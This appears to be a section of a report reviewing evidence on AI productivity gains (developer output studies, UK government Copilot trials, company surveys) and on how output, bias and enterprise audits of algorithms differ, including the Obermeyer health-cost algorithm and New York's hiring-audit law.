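To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. AI could have caused that too, for example through better models, but the researchers can't tell from the data.

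The 1.5 is itself uncertain, because nobody randomly assigned developers to use AI and the size of the effect depends on the method. If the effect is treated as a single step when a developer starts using AI, the simplest model gives an estimate of 42%. Controlling for company-wide changes each month lowers it to 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but it would also be fair to quote the lower figures.

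Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing all this code was harder. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though slower damage to the code might not show up in this measure.

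The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer, that is roughly $19 per pull request, excluding salaries. The company met its goal for the number of code changes, but the study has no figures for sales, customers or profit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the changes were worth the cost.

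Other companies may have had more trouble with quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

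| What the researchers counted | Output with AI ÷ output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The same developers made 180% more commits and 30% more releases, so the reported gain depends on which of the two is counted.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where an extra release might be worth more.

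### Why gains on tasks shrink

A team whose reviewers can check only ten changes a week gains little from writing thirty. Economists call this a weak-link problem, because the slowest step limits the whole process. Demirer and colleagues measure it with the elasticity of substitution between code and human work, which describes how easily one can replace the other. They estimate a low value, 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work, while at high values code could largely replace that work.

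A simplified version with one step shows what that figure implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent turning it into a product, both set at 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With unlimited code it would rise by 26%. The equal weights are invented and the researchers' own model has several steps, but it has the same kind of ceiling. Past a certain point, a company gains more from speeding up its reviewers than from buying a better code writer.

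Skipping a slow step saves time now but may lose more later. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in an experiment on checking AI drafts. The prompt gave reviewers an error rate of 3% for a drafter whose true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews they looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Trusting the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But the prompt set the time lost to a wrong figure at 600 minutes, so the average draft lost 135 minutes later on. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a wrong figure lost less than about 95 minutes. The 600 minutes is an assumption, and a real office would have to find out how much time its own mistakes take up.

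### The British government's Copilot trials

From late 2024, several British government departments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Their estimates of the time it saved vary, partly because the departments used different methods to measure it.

The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Analysts calculated this from a survey in which users chose a range, such as "more than an hour", for the time they thought they saved. The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes.

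Only 7,115 people answered. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That figure is too low, since about 80% of licence holders used Copilot in any given month. However, people who liked Copilot were probably more willing to answer the survey. The experiment also had no comparison group. A ministerial statement to MPs, published by UK Parliament (2025), nevertheless described the experiment as having used "a robust methodology".

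For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, then adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This design is better, but staff still reported their own times, the department hadn't measured anything before the trial, and licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues.

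HMRC, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week, after HMRC adjusted the answers for uneven use and for bias in who responded.

| Trial | How it estimated the saving | Saving per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes |
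| Work and Pensions | Users' reports compared with non-users' | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | Users' own estimates, adjusted for bias; licences allocated at random | About 12 minutes |

The estimates are smaller in the trials with more careful methods. This could be a coincidence, since there are only three trials and they involved different staff, but we would also expect it if enthusiasm inflates the estimates from simple surveys.

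The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 Copilot licences, asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysts corrected these figures by counting the time as lost if someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot.

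The correction cut the average saving from using Copilot for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and for brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people often made pictures that nobody had needed before. Drafting documents held up best, with a saving of 1.3 hours. The correction may undervalue new work, since a summary that nobody would have written without Copilot could still be useful. But without it, the estimates would count time as saved on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

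Analysts also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes on average, compared with 42 for the others, and did it better. They took longer to analyse data in Excel, 25 minutes against 21, and scored lower for accuracy. They made PowerPoint slides almost eight minutes faster, but averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the other group averaged 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which staff had reported saving time on data analysis.

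The department found no robust evidence that the time savings from Copilot had made it more productive. This doesn't show that Copilot fails to improve productivity, because productivity wasn't one of the evaluation's main questions and the evaluation collected little data on it. Staff said they spent the saved time on work such as policy and strategy, on training, or on a lunchtime walk.

At $30 an hour, even the 60 minutes a week saved at HMRC would easily cover a $30 monthly licence, but only if staff put the time to use, as the lender's support team did. Microsoft points out that nine of the 12 organisations in the cross-government trial kept their licences. That shows they were satisfied, but they decided without a measurement of what the saved time had produced.

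The Netherlands Court of Audit covered far more systems in its 2024 inventory of AI in central government. It asked organisations whether each of their own systems met expectations, so the answers are the organisations' opinions. A system can also meet low expectations without achieving much.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys are the only source that covers thousands of organisations, but they are the weakest evidence of what AI caused. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37% figure had hardly changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI widely had risen from 38% to 44%.

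The 80% and 37% figures are opinions about different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much benefit is lost before it reaches the accounts. An employee can notice without any data that work is going faster, but an effect on profit is hard to see even for people who work with the accounts. An answer of "some effect" could also mean 0.1% of profit or 20%, so the total effect could have grown while the 37% stayed the same.

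About 6% of respondents were what McKinsey calls high performers, who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey recommends such redesign and sells advice on it. The advice may be good, but the comparison rests on 92 people, and successful companies may have more money to reorganise. High performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact. Measurement may help companies succeed with AI, or companies that measure may just be more likely to have a profit figure to report.

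Programmers report much larger effects. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects they had its earlier trial in mind. If so, knowing about the gap between felt and measured speed may make people more cautious.

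The worst figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which many headlines turned into "95% of AI pilots fail". Critics objected to its sample (52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects) and to its definition of success. The 5% that succeeded were organisations that had put a specialised AI tool to use and, according to users or executives, had seen a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit would count as a failure. By the report's figures, only about 20% of organisations had piloted such a tool, so about a quarter of those that piloted one succeeded.

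### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured involved models from early 2025. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so it is a mistake to quote the figure as a fact about today's tools. METR itself believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that code completion raised commits by 40%, and that adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%.

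Official evaluations are often out of date by the time they are published. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its Copilot trial in March 2025 and published the results in January 2026. By then its staff had been able to use a free version for nine months, so the trial's comparison with people who had no Copilot no longer reflected the choice the department faced.

Better models don't automatically bring an organisation better results. One study checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three major model releases and found no clear sign that they did. The test was weak because few developers were still working without AI, and it would miss any improvement that reached everyone at once. A new model can make old estimates of time saved obsolete, but what older studies show about measurement remains useful. New models don't make it easier for staff to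 know how long their work would have taken without AI.

### Are the benefits late or overstated?

Optimists compare AI with office computers. Companies invested heavily in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s, but it raised productivity only after a delay, in firms that also reorganised their work and trained their staff. In their own company, He and colleagues see the same pattern. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached 1.5 times the old level only with continued use. If that is typical, a three-month pilot will miss most of the benefit.

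Their data support this explanation less well than they first seem to. The average developer's output was 1.32 times its level before adoption after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine, so time alone made little difference. The amount of use mattered much more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. But productive people may use AI more because they have more to do, so getting light users to use it more might not triple their output.

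The main argument that AI's benefits are overstated is that people perceive larger benefits than researchers measure. Forecasts have also been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Companies can benefit from AI in other ways, but many expected to turn saved time into money by reducing their workforce.

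The evidence that people overestimate the time they save is stronger than the evidence that large profits are coming. The gains in software output still look real, and the trials from early 2025 probably understate them. People can use the argument that the benefits are delayed to excuse any disappointing result, unless they say in advance what should improve and by when. If slow human review is holding the benefits back, for example, reviews should speed up as the organisation adapts. At the company He and colleagues studied, detailed reviews never returned to their earlier speed, and the company kept up by letting more of its code skip human review.

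## Why one system can pass one audit and fail another

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a leading example. The software predicted medical costs well, but it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose.

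### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The study used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients who scored above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. The researchers then simulated a version without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

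The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race, and hospitals used that prediction to judge who needed help. Cost was a proxy target, a convenient substitute for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest this may be due to trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, among other reasons. Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses, but one will see specialists and need $12,000 of care, while the other can't get time off work and will receive only $8,000 of care. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower.

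An output audit that used cost as its criterion would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the gap was also small among patients with the highest scores. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

A bias audit that calculated only impact ratios would have missed the problem too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. The disadvantage to Black patients appears when an auditor compares patients who are equally ill.

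The researchers trained three new versions on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows what share of all costs and illnesses belonged to the 3% of patients each version ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
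| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An enterprise audit would have to start from the hospital's goal. If that was better health, the version that predicted illness looks best. If it was to save money, avoidable cost seems a better target than total cost, because a programme can save only costs that it can prevent. The version that predicted avoidable costs found more of them and also chose more Black patients, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget had a reason to switch. None of these figures shows that the programme saved money or improved anyone's health. The patients with the highest avoidable costs may not be the ones nurses can help most, and the hospital would need a trial to find out.

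Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the algorithm's prediction target corrected much more. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

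### Do accurate outputs bring business value?

A more accurate system is worth more to an organisation only if the accuracy measure reflects something the organisation wants and the extra accuracy changes what people do by enough to cover its cost. Many organisations assume that a more accurate system will be worth more to them.

*Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that the travel site Booking.com used hundreds of machine-learning models and tested them all in randomised experiments. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), by the same three researchers, compares improvements in models' offline quality, measured on past data, with changes in business results. *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the 2019 paper, reports a correlation of −0.1 across 23 models that sorted or ranked things. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose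 together, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, which is consistent with a modest link but not a close one.

The researchers suggest several explanations. A model may already have captured most of the available value. The old and new versions may agree so often that few customers see a change. If they make the same recommendation to 95% of users, a 2% rise in bookings among the rest adds only 0.1% overall. Predictions that are too good can unsettle people. A model can also get better at the wrong thing. One learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. People clicked on them, presumably to compare, but then had so many similar options that fewer of them booked.

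A more accurate model could also lose money if it takes longer to answer. Booking.com found that making its pages about 30% slower reduced conversion by about 0.5%. Its machine-learning projects still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. The weak correlation concerns further improvements to models the company already had.

The best evidence that output performance can predict business results comes from Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search-ranking models by showing real customers a mix of both models' results and counting the units sold. In 101 pairs, one model sold significantly more than the other. In 97% of those, the better-selling model also scored higher on the best offline measures.

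Those measures scored a ranking by whether it placed products that customers had bought near the top, which is very close to counting sales. When the researchers scored the same rankings by each product's estimated probability of purchase, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%, depending on the formula and on whether they included the close pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So the right measure of accuracy can predict a business result very well, but Amazon needed live experiments to learn which measure that was. The business result in this case was units sold, which is different from profit.

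The choice of business measure can also reverse an audit's result. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports on a test at the online retailer OTTO, which divided its users into five groups and showed them about 26.5 million recommendations. Higher recall, the share of relevant products that appear among the top 20 recommendations, predicted more clicks but a lower conversion rate. Favouring recall still led to more units sold, so an auditor who took conversion as the goal would have advised against a change that increased sales.

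More recent results are similar. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with live results for 20 candidate models that suggest code as a programmer types. No association was statistically significant after correction, but each phase of the project had at most ten experiments, enough to detect only strong associations. The final model completed code more accurately than its predecessor on a benchmark, but in the live test, where it also had to replace a separate completion model, users accepted and kept 13% fewer characters. After Microsoft changed how the editor handled and displayed the suggestions, the drop with the same model shrank to 3%, which could easily be chance. Nobody could have predicted that difference from an output audit of the model alone.

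Some companies report a closer match. At one delivery platform, offline gains in earlier ranking models had consistently led to better live results, according to *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026). Pinterest's experience may explain why companies differ. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) found that replaying past traffic predicted almost exactly how often a new system would show shopping content, because the system controls that directly. The replay predicted clicks less precisely and indicated only a trend in what people did later in their visit. The further a business result is from the system's output, the less well an output audit can predict it. Academic researchers often can't check the link, since public datasets rarely contain prices or profits, as *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) points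 out.

### Should auditors first check that the system works?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who worry about the ethics of AI too often assume that it works. The researchers reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of an AI or data-driven system reportedly did harm, and sorted them by cause. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others relied on bad data. Idaho threw out two-thirds of its records because of errors, built a formula to set disability assistance from the rest, and used it to cut people's support. The researchers selected cases of failure, so the collection can't show how common failure is, but it shows that organisations use broken systems for serious decisions.

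Raji and colleagues conclude that functionality should come first, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and shouldn't be on the market. The MD Anderson cancer center ended its work with IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results, and a bias audit would hardly have changed that decision. Raji and colleagues add that performance claims are often easier to test than ethical ones and harder for a company to dispute.

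They also complain that audits of hiring tools check the four-fifths rule but rarely test whether the tool picks good workers. Neither outside team that examined pymetrics tested whether its games predicted job performance. This omission affects the bias audit itself, because an employer can't justify a gap between groups if the tool measures nothing relevant to the job.

A hiring tool that is no better than chance can also discriminate, and the discrimination may be quicker to detect than the poor performance. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career break, although breaks have nothing to do with how well people do the job. Of 100 men and 100 women, it rejects 10 men and 40 women. Half of all the applicants would be good workers, and so would half of the 150 people it passes, so it is no better than chance. An output auditor could establish this only after the new staff had worked for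 some time. A bias auditor needs only the list of who passed, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. If the bias audit were delayed until the tool was shown to work, the tool would keep rejecting women at a higher rate in the meantime.

Auditors can't always settle whether a system works before considering bias. The health-cost algorithm worked if its job was to predict cost. Raji and colleagues would probably answer that its job was to find people in need, and they count unsuitable proxies as a kind of failure. But only a comparison of Black and white patients exposed this one. Raji and colleagues also admit that functionality is hard to define. A product can meet its vendor's specification without solving the customer's problem, and a definition based on everyone's expectations would include most ethical complaints.

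The argument holds best for tools not yet in use. If one fails its output audit, the organisation can drop it and save the cost of further audits. Once a tool is making decisions, there is little reason to delay the bias audit. Even after the organisation withdraws the tool, someone may need to find out whom it harmed.

### Is bias only a matter of uneven accuracy?

If a system disadvantages a group by making more mistakes about its members, an auditor could report the error rates for each group and skip the separate bias audit. Facial recognition is one example. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of at least 95%, although it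 had promoted the service with settings of 80% or 85%. A stricter setting or a better model could reduce both the errors and the gap between groups.

However, a system can produce a large disparity without making any errors. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B were good borrowers. A perfect tool would approve exactly those 70 people, and the impact ratio would still be 0.4. Someone still has to investigate the cause of the gap. If the lender charges group B a higher interest rate, some of that group would default only because their payments are larger, and the tool would be accurately predicting defaults that the lender had caused.

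A defender of the argument can reply that such cases do involve an error when measured against a better target. This reply fits the health-cost algorithm well, because it was right about cost but wrong about need, and more wrong for Black patients. But no analysis of its errors in predicting cost would have revealed that. An auditor had to question the target, which an output audit that accepts the owner's criterion doesn't do. The reply fits the loan example badly, because the lender wants to predict repayment, and a different target would not make the tool's predictions wrong.

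A biased tool can also make no errors when there are more good applicants than jobs. Say ten equally good applicants want five jobs, and a tool breaks the tie by preferring names common in group A. All five people it picks do the job well, so it meets any criterion based on the quality of those hired. One could count the five good applicants it rejected as errors, but any method would have rejected five. The fault is in how the tool chose between them, which a paired test would show directly.

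The two audits can still share much of their work. An auditor who has established the right answers for 1,000 cases should also calculate accuracy for each group, which takes little extra work. But the bias audit needs its own criterion, because equal accuracy doesn't determine whether a gap between groups is acceptable.

### Every combination of pass and fail

None of these arguments shows that one audit can replace another, so all eight combinations of passes and fails are possible. The table's verdicts on real systems depend on the stated criteria.

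| Output | Bias | Enterprise | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Invented: a tool copies figures from payslips with very few errors for any group, and saves more than its target |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Invented: the lender's support assistant, if its drafts are accurate for all groups of customers, because it loses $500 a month |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Real: the health-cost algorithm, if the output criterion is predicting cost and the programme saved the hospital money |
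| Pass | Fail | Fail | Invented: the lender's loan tool, if the lender can't justify the impact ratio of 0.75, because it saves $5 per application instead of $20 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Invented: only 20% of a forgery tool's flags are right, below the required 25%, but false alarms are equally common in every group and the fraud it stops is worth far more than the checks cost |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Real: a facial-recognition pilot by New York's transit authority, if the bias criterion is equal error rates |
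| Fail | Fail | Pass | Invented: a tenant-screening tool confuses people with similar names, mostly in one ethnic group, but is cheaper for landlords than manual checks |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Invented: the hiring tool that rejects people with career breaks, if it also costs more than it saves |

Raji and colleagues report that the New York pilot had an error rate of 100%, so it must have had the same error rate for every group. The authority went ahead with the programme anyway.

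An inaccurate tool can be good for the business using it when its mistakes harm someone else. Raji and colleagues describe a man whom the screening company RealPage wrongly reported as having an arrest record. He lost a chance at low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. A landlord loses very little by turning away such an applicant if another tenant is waiting, so an enterprise audit based only on the landlord's costs would miss the mistake.

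### Auditing process and outcomes together

Assessors can catch such problems earlier by examining how an organisation built and chose its system as well as what the system does. In the assurance framework of Kim and colleagues, they interview everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, then grade both the process and its results against a rubric of good practice.

The researchers tried the framework on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early evidence that the framework is usable and identifies problems specific to each system. They don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields.

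Interviews like these might have exposed the flaw in the health-cost algorithm without any patient data. An assessor could have asked the hospital what the programme was for, asked the developers what the algorithm predicted, and noticed that the answers differed. But predicting cost was standard in the industry, so an assessor who judged the process by that standard could well have approved it. Comparing equally ill patients would still have been necessary.

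### When the criteria conflict

Suppose the lender lowers the loan tool's cut-off for everyone. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, but the share of borrowers who keep up their payments falls from 95% to 93%. The old cut-off fails the bias criterion unless the lender can justify the gap, while the new one fails both the 94% output criterion and the business condition that loan losses must not rise.

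Before accepting that the lender has to choose, the auditor should check whether another option meets all the criteria. For example, applicants' rent payment records might identify more good borrowers in group B. When the researchers tried a different target, the hospital's conflict between saving money and treating patients fairly turned out to be smaller than it had looked.

If the conflict remains, the auditor can work out what each choice would cost. If each default costs the lender $3,000, two more defaults per 100 loans cost $6,000, or $60 per loan. The lender may find that acceptable or be unable to afford it. It should have decided before the audit which criteria were fixed limits and which it was prepared to trade. A legal requirement is a fixed limit, but the lender can usually relax a repayment target it chose for itself.

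A combined audit should therefore report three separate verdicts and the trade-offs between them, rather than a single score. If the results were averaged, a large enough saving could offset any amount of discrimination, and the people who benefited from the saving would rarely be those the tool had turned away.

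## Who does the audits, what access they get and what the law requires

The lender could have its own risk team audit the loan tool, hire an outside firm, or leave the audit to regulators and journalists. Even if they all reported the same impact ratio, a reader would have reason to trust some of them more than others, depending largely on who chose the question, who supplied the data and who could have stopped publication.

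### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, places audits and similar assessments on two scales, scope and independence. Scope ranges from looking for any harm a system might do to testing one measure against one threshold. Independence depends on how much control the audited organisation has over which systems the auditor sees, what the auditor may ask and whether the findings become public.

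An audit's scope and independence can vary separately. A reporter who interviews rejected borrowers about anything that went wrong has a broad scope and a lot of independence, while a lender's own analyst who calculates an impact ratio has little of either. Bogen thinks narrow tests are good at prompting action because a missed threshold is hard to ignore, but warns against relying on them alone. For example, New York's hiring audits don't cover age, so a tool could reject every applicant over 60 and still have excellent published ratios.

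Internal auditors can talk to the engineers, examine a system before release and get faults fixed before anyone is harmed. But they may need a manager's approval to pursue a question or share an answer, and company lawyers may discourage them from writing down anything a court could later demand. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Some internal auditors are more independent than others. The engineers who built the loan tool want to launch it, while an audit team that reports to the board has less at stake in the launch date.

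Commissioned auditors are outsiders under contract to the company they audit. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue let people read the report only if they accepted a legal agreement, and the report left out how much influence the company had over the wording. The pymetrics auditors had better terms, with payment in advance and a right to publish, and made their contract and audit protocol public. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as an apparent conflict of interest. A fixed fee removes the incentive to sell a passing result, but the auditor may still want next year's contract, or want other companies to see it as easy to work with.

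Bringing in outsiders does not make an evaluation independent. METR has helped AI developers test their models, but according to Bogen, it has said that nobody should treat this work as meaningful oversight.

Journalists, academics and campaign groups with no ties to the company can investigate what they like and publish everything they find, but they usually have poor access. They can test only the public version of a system, after it has had time to do harm, and they may not notice when the company changes it.

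Legal powers can give an auditor both access and independence. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over discrimination in its housing advertisements. The settlement required an outside reviewer to check Meta's quarterly compliance reports against agreed measures. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose someone else. The settlement also listed the information Meta had to hand over and let the two sides take disputes to the court.

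### What each kind of access can show

The table shows what an auditor can learn from four kinds of access to a system such as the loan tool or a hiring tool.

| Access | Output audit | Bias audit | Enterprise audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Error rates on cases whose answers the auditor already knows | Whether changing a name or another detail changes the result | Very little, except how fast the system responds |
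| Decision logs | Performance on real cases, if someone recorded what happened afterwards | Selection rates for real applicants, if the logs include their groups | How many cases the system handles and how often staff overrule it |
| Model internals | Why the system makes certain mistakes | Which inputs stand in for race or sex | What the system needs to run |
| Company accounts | What different errors cost, and so which matter most | Whether the company could have afforded a fairer alternative | Whether the system met its goal, if there is a comparison group |

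Queries are enough for many output audits and for paired tests. The broadcasters who tested chatbots on the news, for example, needed only the public versions. A loan tool is harder to test this way, because sending a lender invented applications could break fraud laws. Queries also can't show how many people a fault affects. Suppose paired tests show that a hiring tool selects 60% of applicants without a career break and 30% of otherwise identical applicants with one. If 30% of the women who apply and 10% of the men have had a break, the tool selects 51% of the women and 57% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.89. If 60% of the women have had a break instead, the ratio is 0.74. An outsider who doesn't know who applied can't tell which ratio is correct.

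An auditor can answer that question from decision logs, provided they are complete. Suppose a lender gives an auditor 9,200 decisions, in which the loan tool approved 3,000 of 5,000 applicants from group A and 2,100 of 4,200 from group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.83. But the lender's website issued 10,000 reference numbers over the same period. If the missing 800 cases were all rejections from group B, the true ratio is 0.70. An auditor who gets logs from the company should always check the number of decisions against another record.

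Internals can mean the code, the training data, the instructions to the model, or its numerical weights. In a simple credit model, the auditor can see how much a postcode counts. The weights of a large language model are much harder to interpret, and basic documents are often more useful. For example, anyone who knew that the students had trained Workado's detector on research abstracts could have guessed that it would do badly on marketing copy. Queries can also miss problems that are visible in the internals. Bogen points out that a system may pass statistical tests for bias while relying on unacceptable stereotypes.

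Enterprise audits almost always need the company's own records. Demirer and colleagues could count software releases from public data, but they couldn't see whether the releases made money. The lender can refuse to supply the records behind its support assistant's results, or supply them on condition that the findings stay private. Published business results are therefore likely to overrepresent successes, even if every figure is correct.

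### Employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses the access problem for bias audits by requiring employers to have the audit done and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13.

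The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one but decided that a manager's judgment counted for more, in which case the law wouldn't cover the tool. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to announce it, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

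Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may help explain this too. Suppose 100 employers test their tools privately and 80 get ratios above 0.8. If those 80 publish and the other 20 decide that the law doesn't apply to them, every published ratio is above 0.8. A reader would see the same results if all 100 tools were fair and 20 employers had forgotten to publish. The published audits are therefore evidence about the tools they cover, but not about hiring tools in New York in general.

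The study also found that the documents were of limited use to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and use.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. In it, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

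The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. Hoodline (2026), reporting on a council proposal that followed the audit, says the department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the period. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, had already told the city council that there had been few complaints. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, she also said that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for this law.

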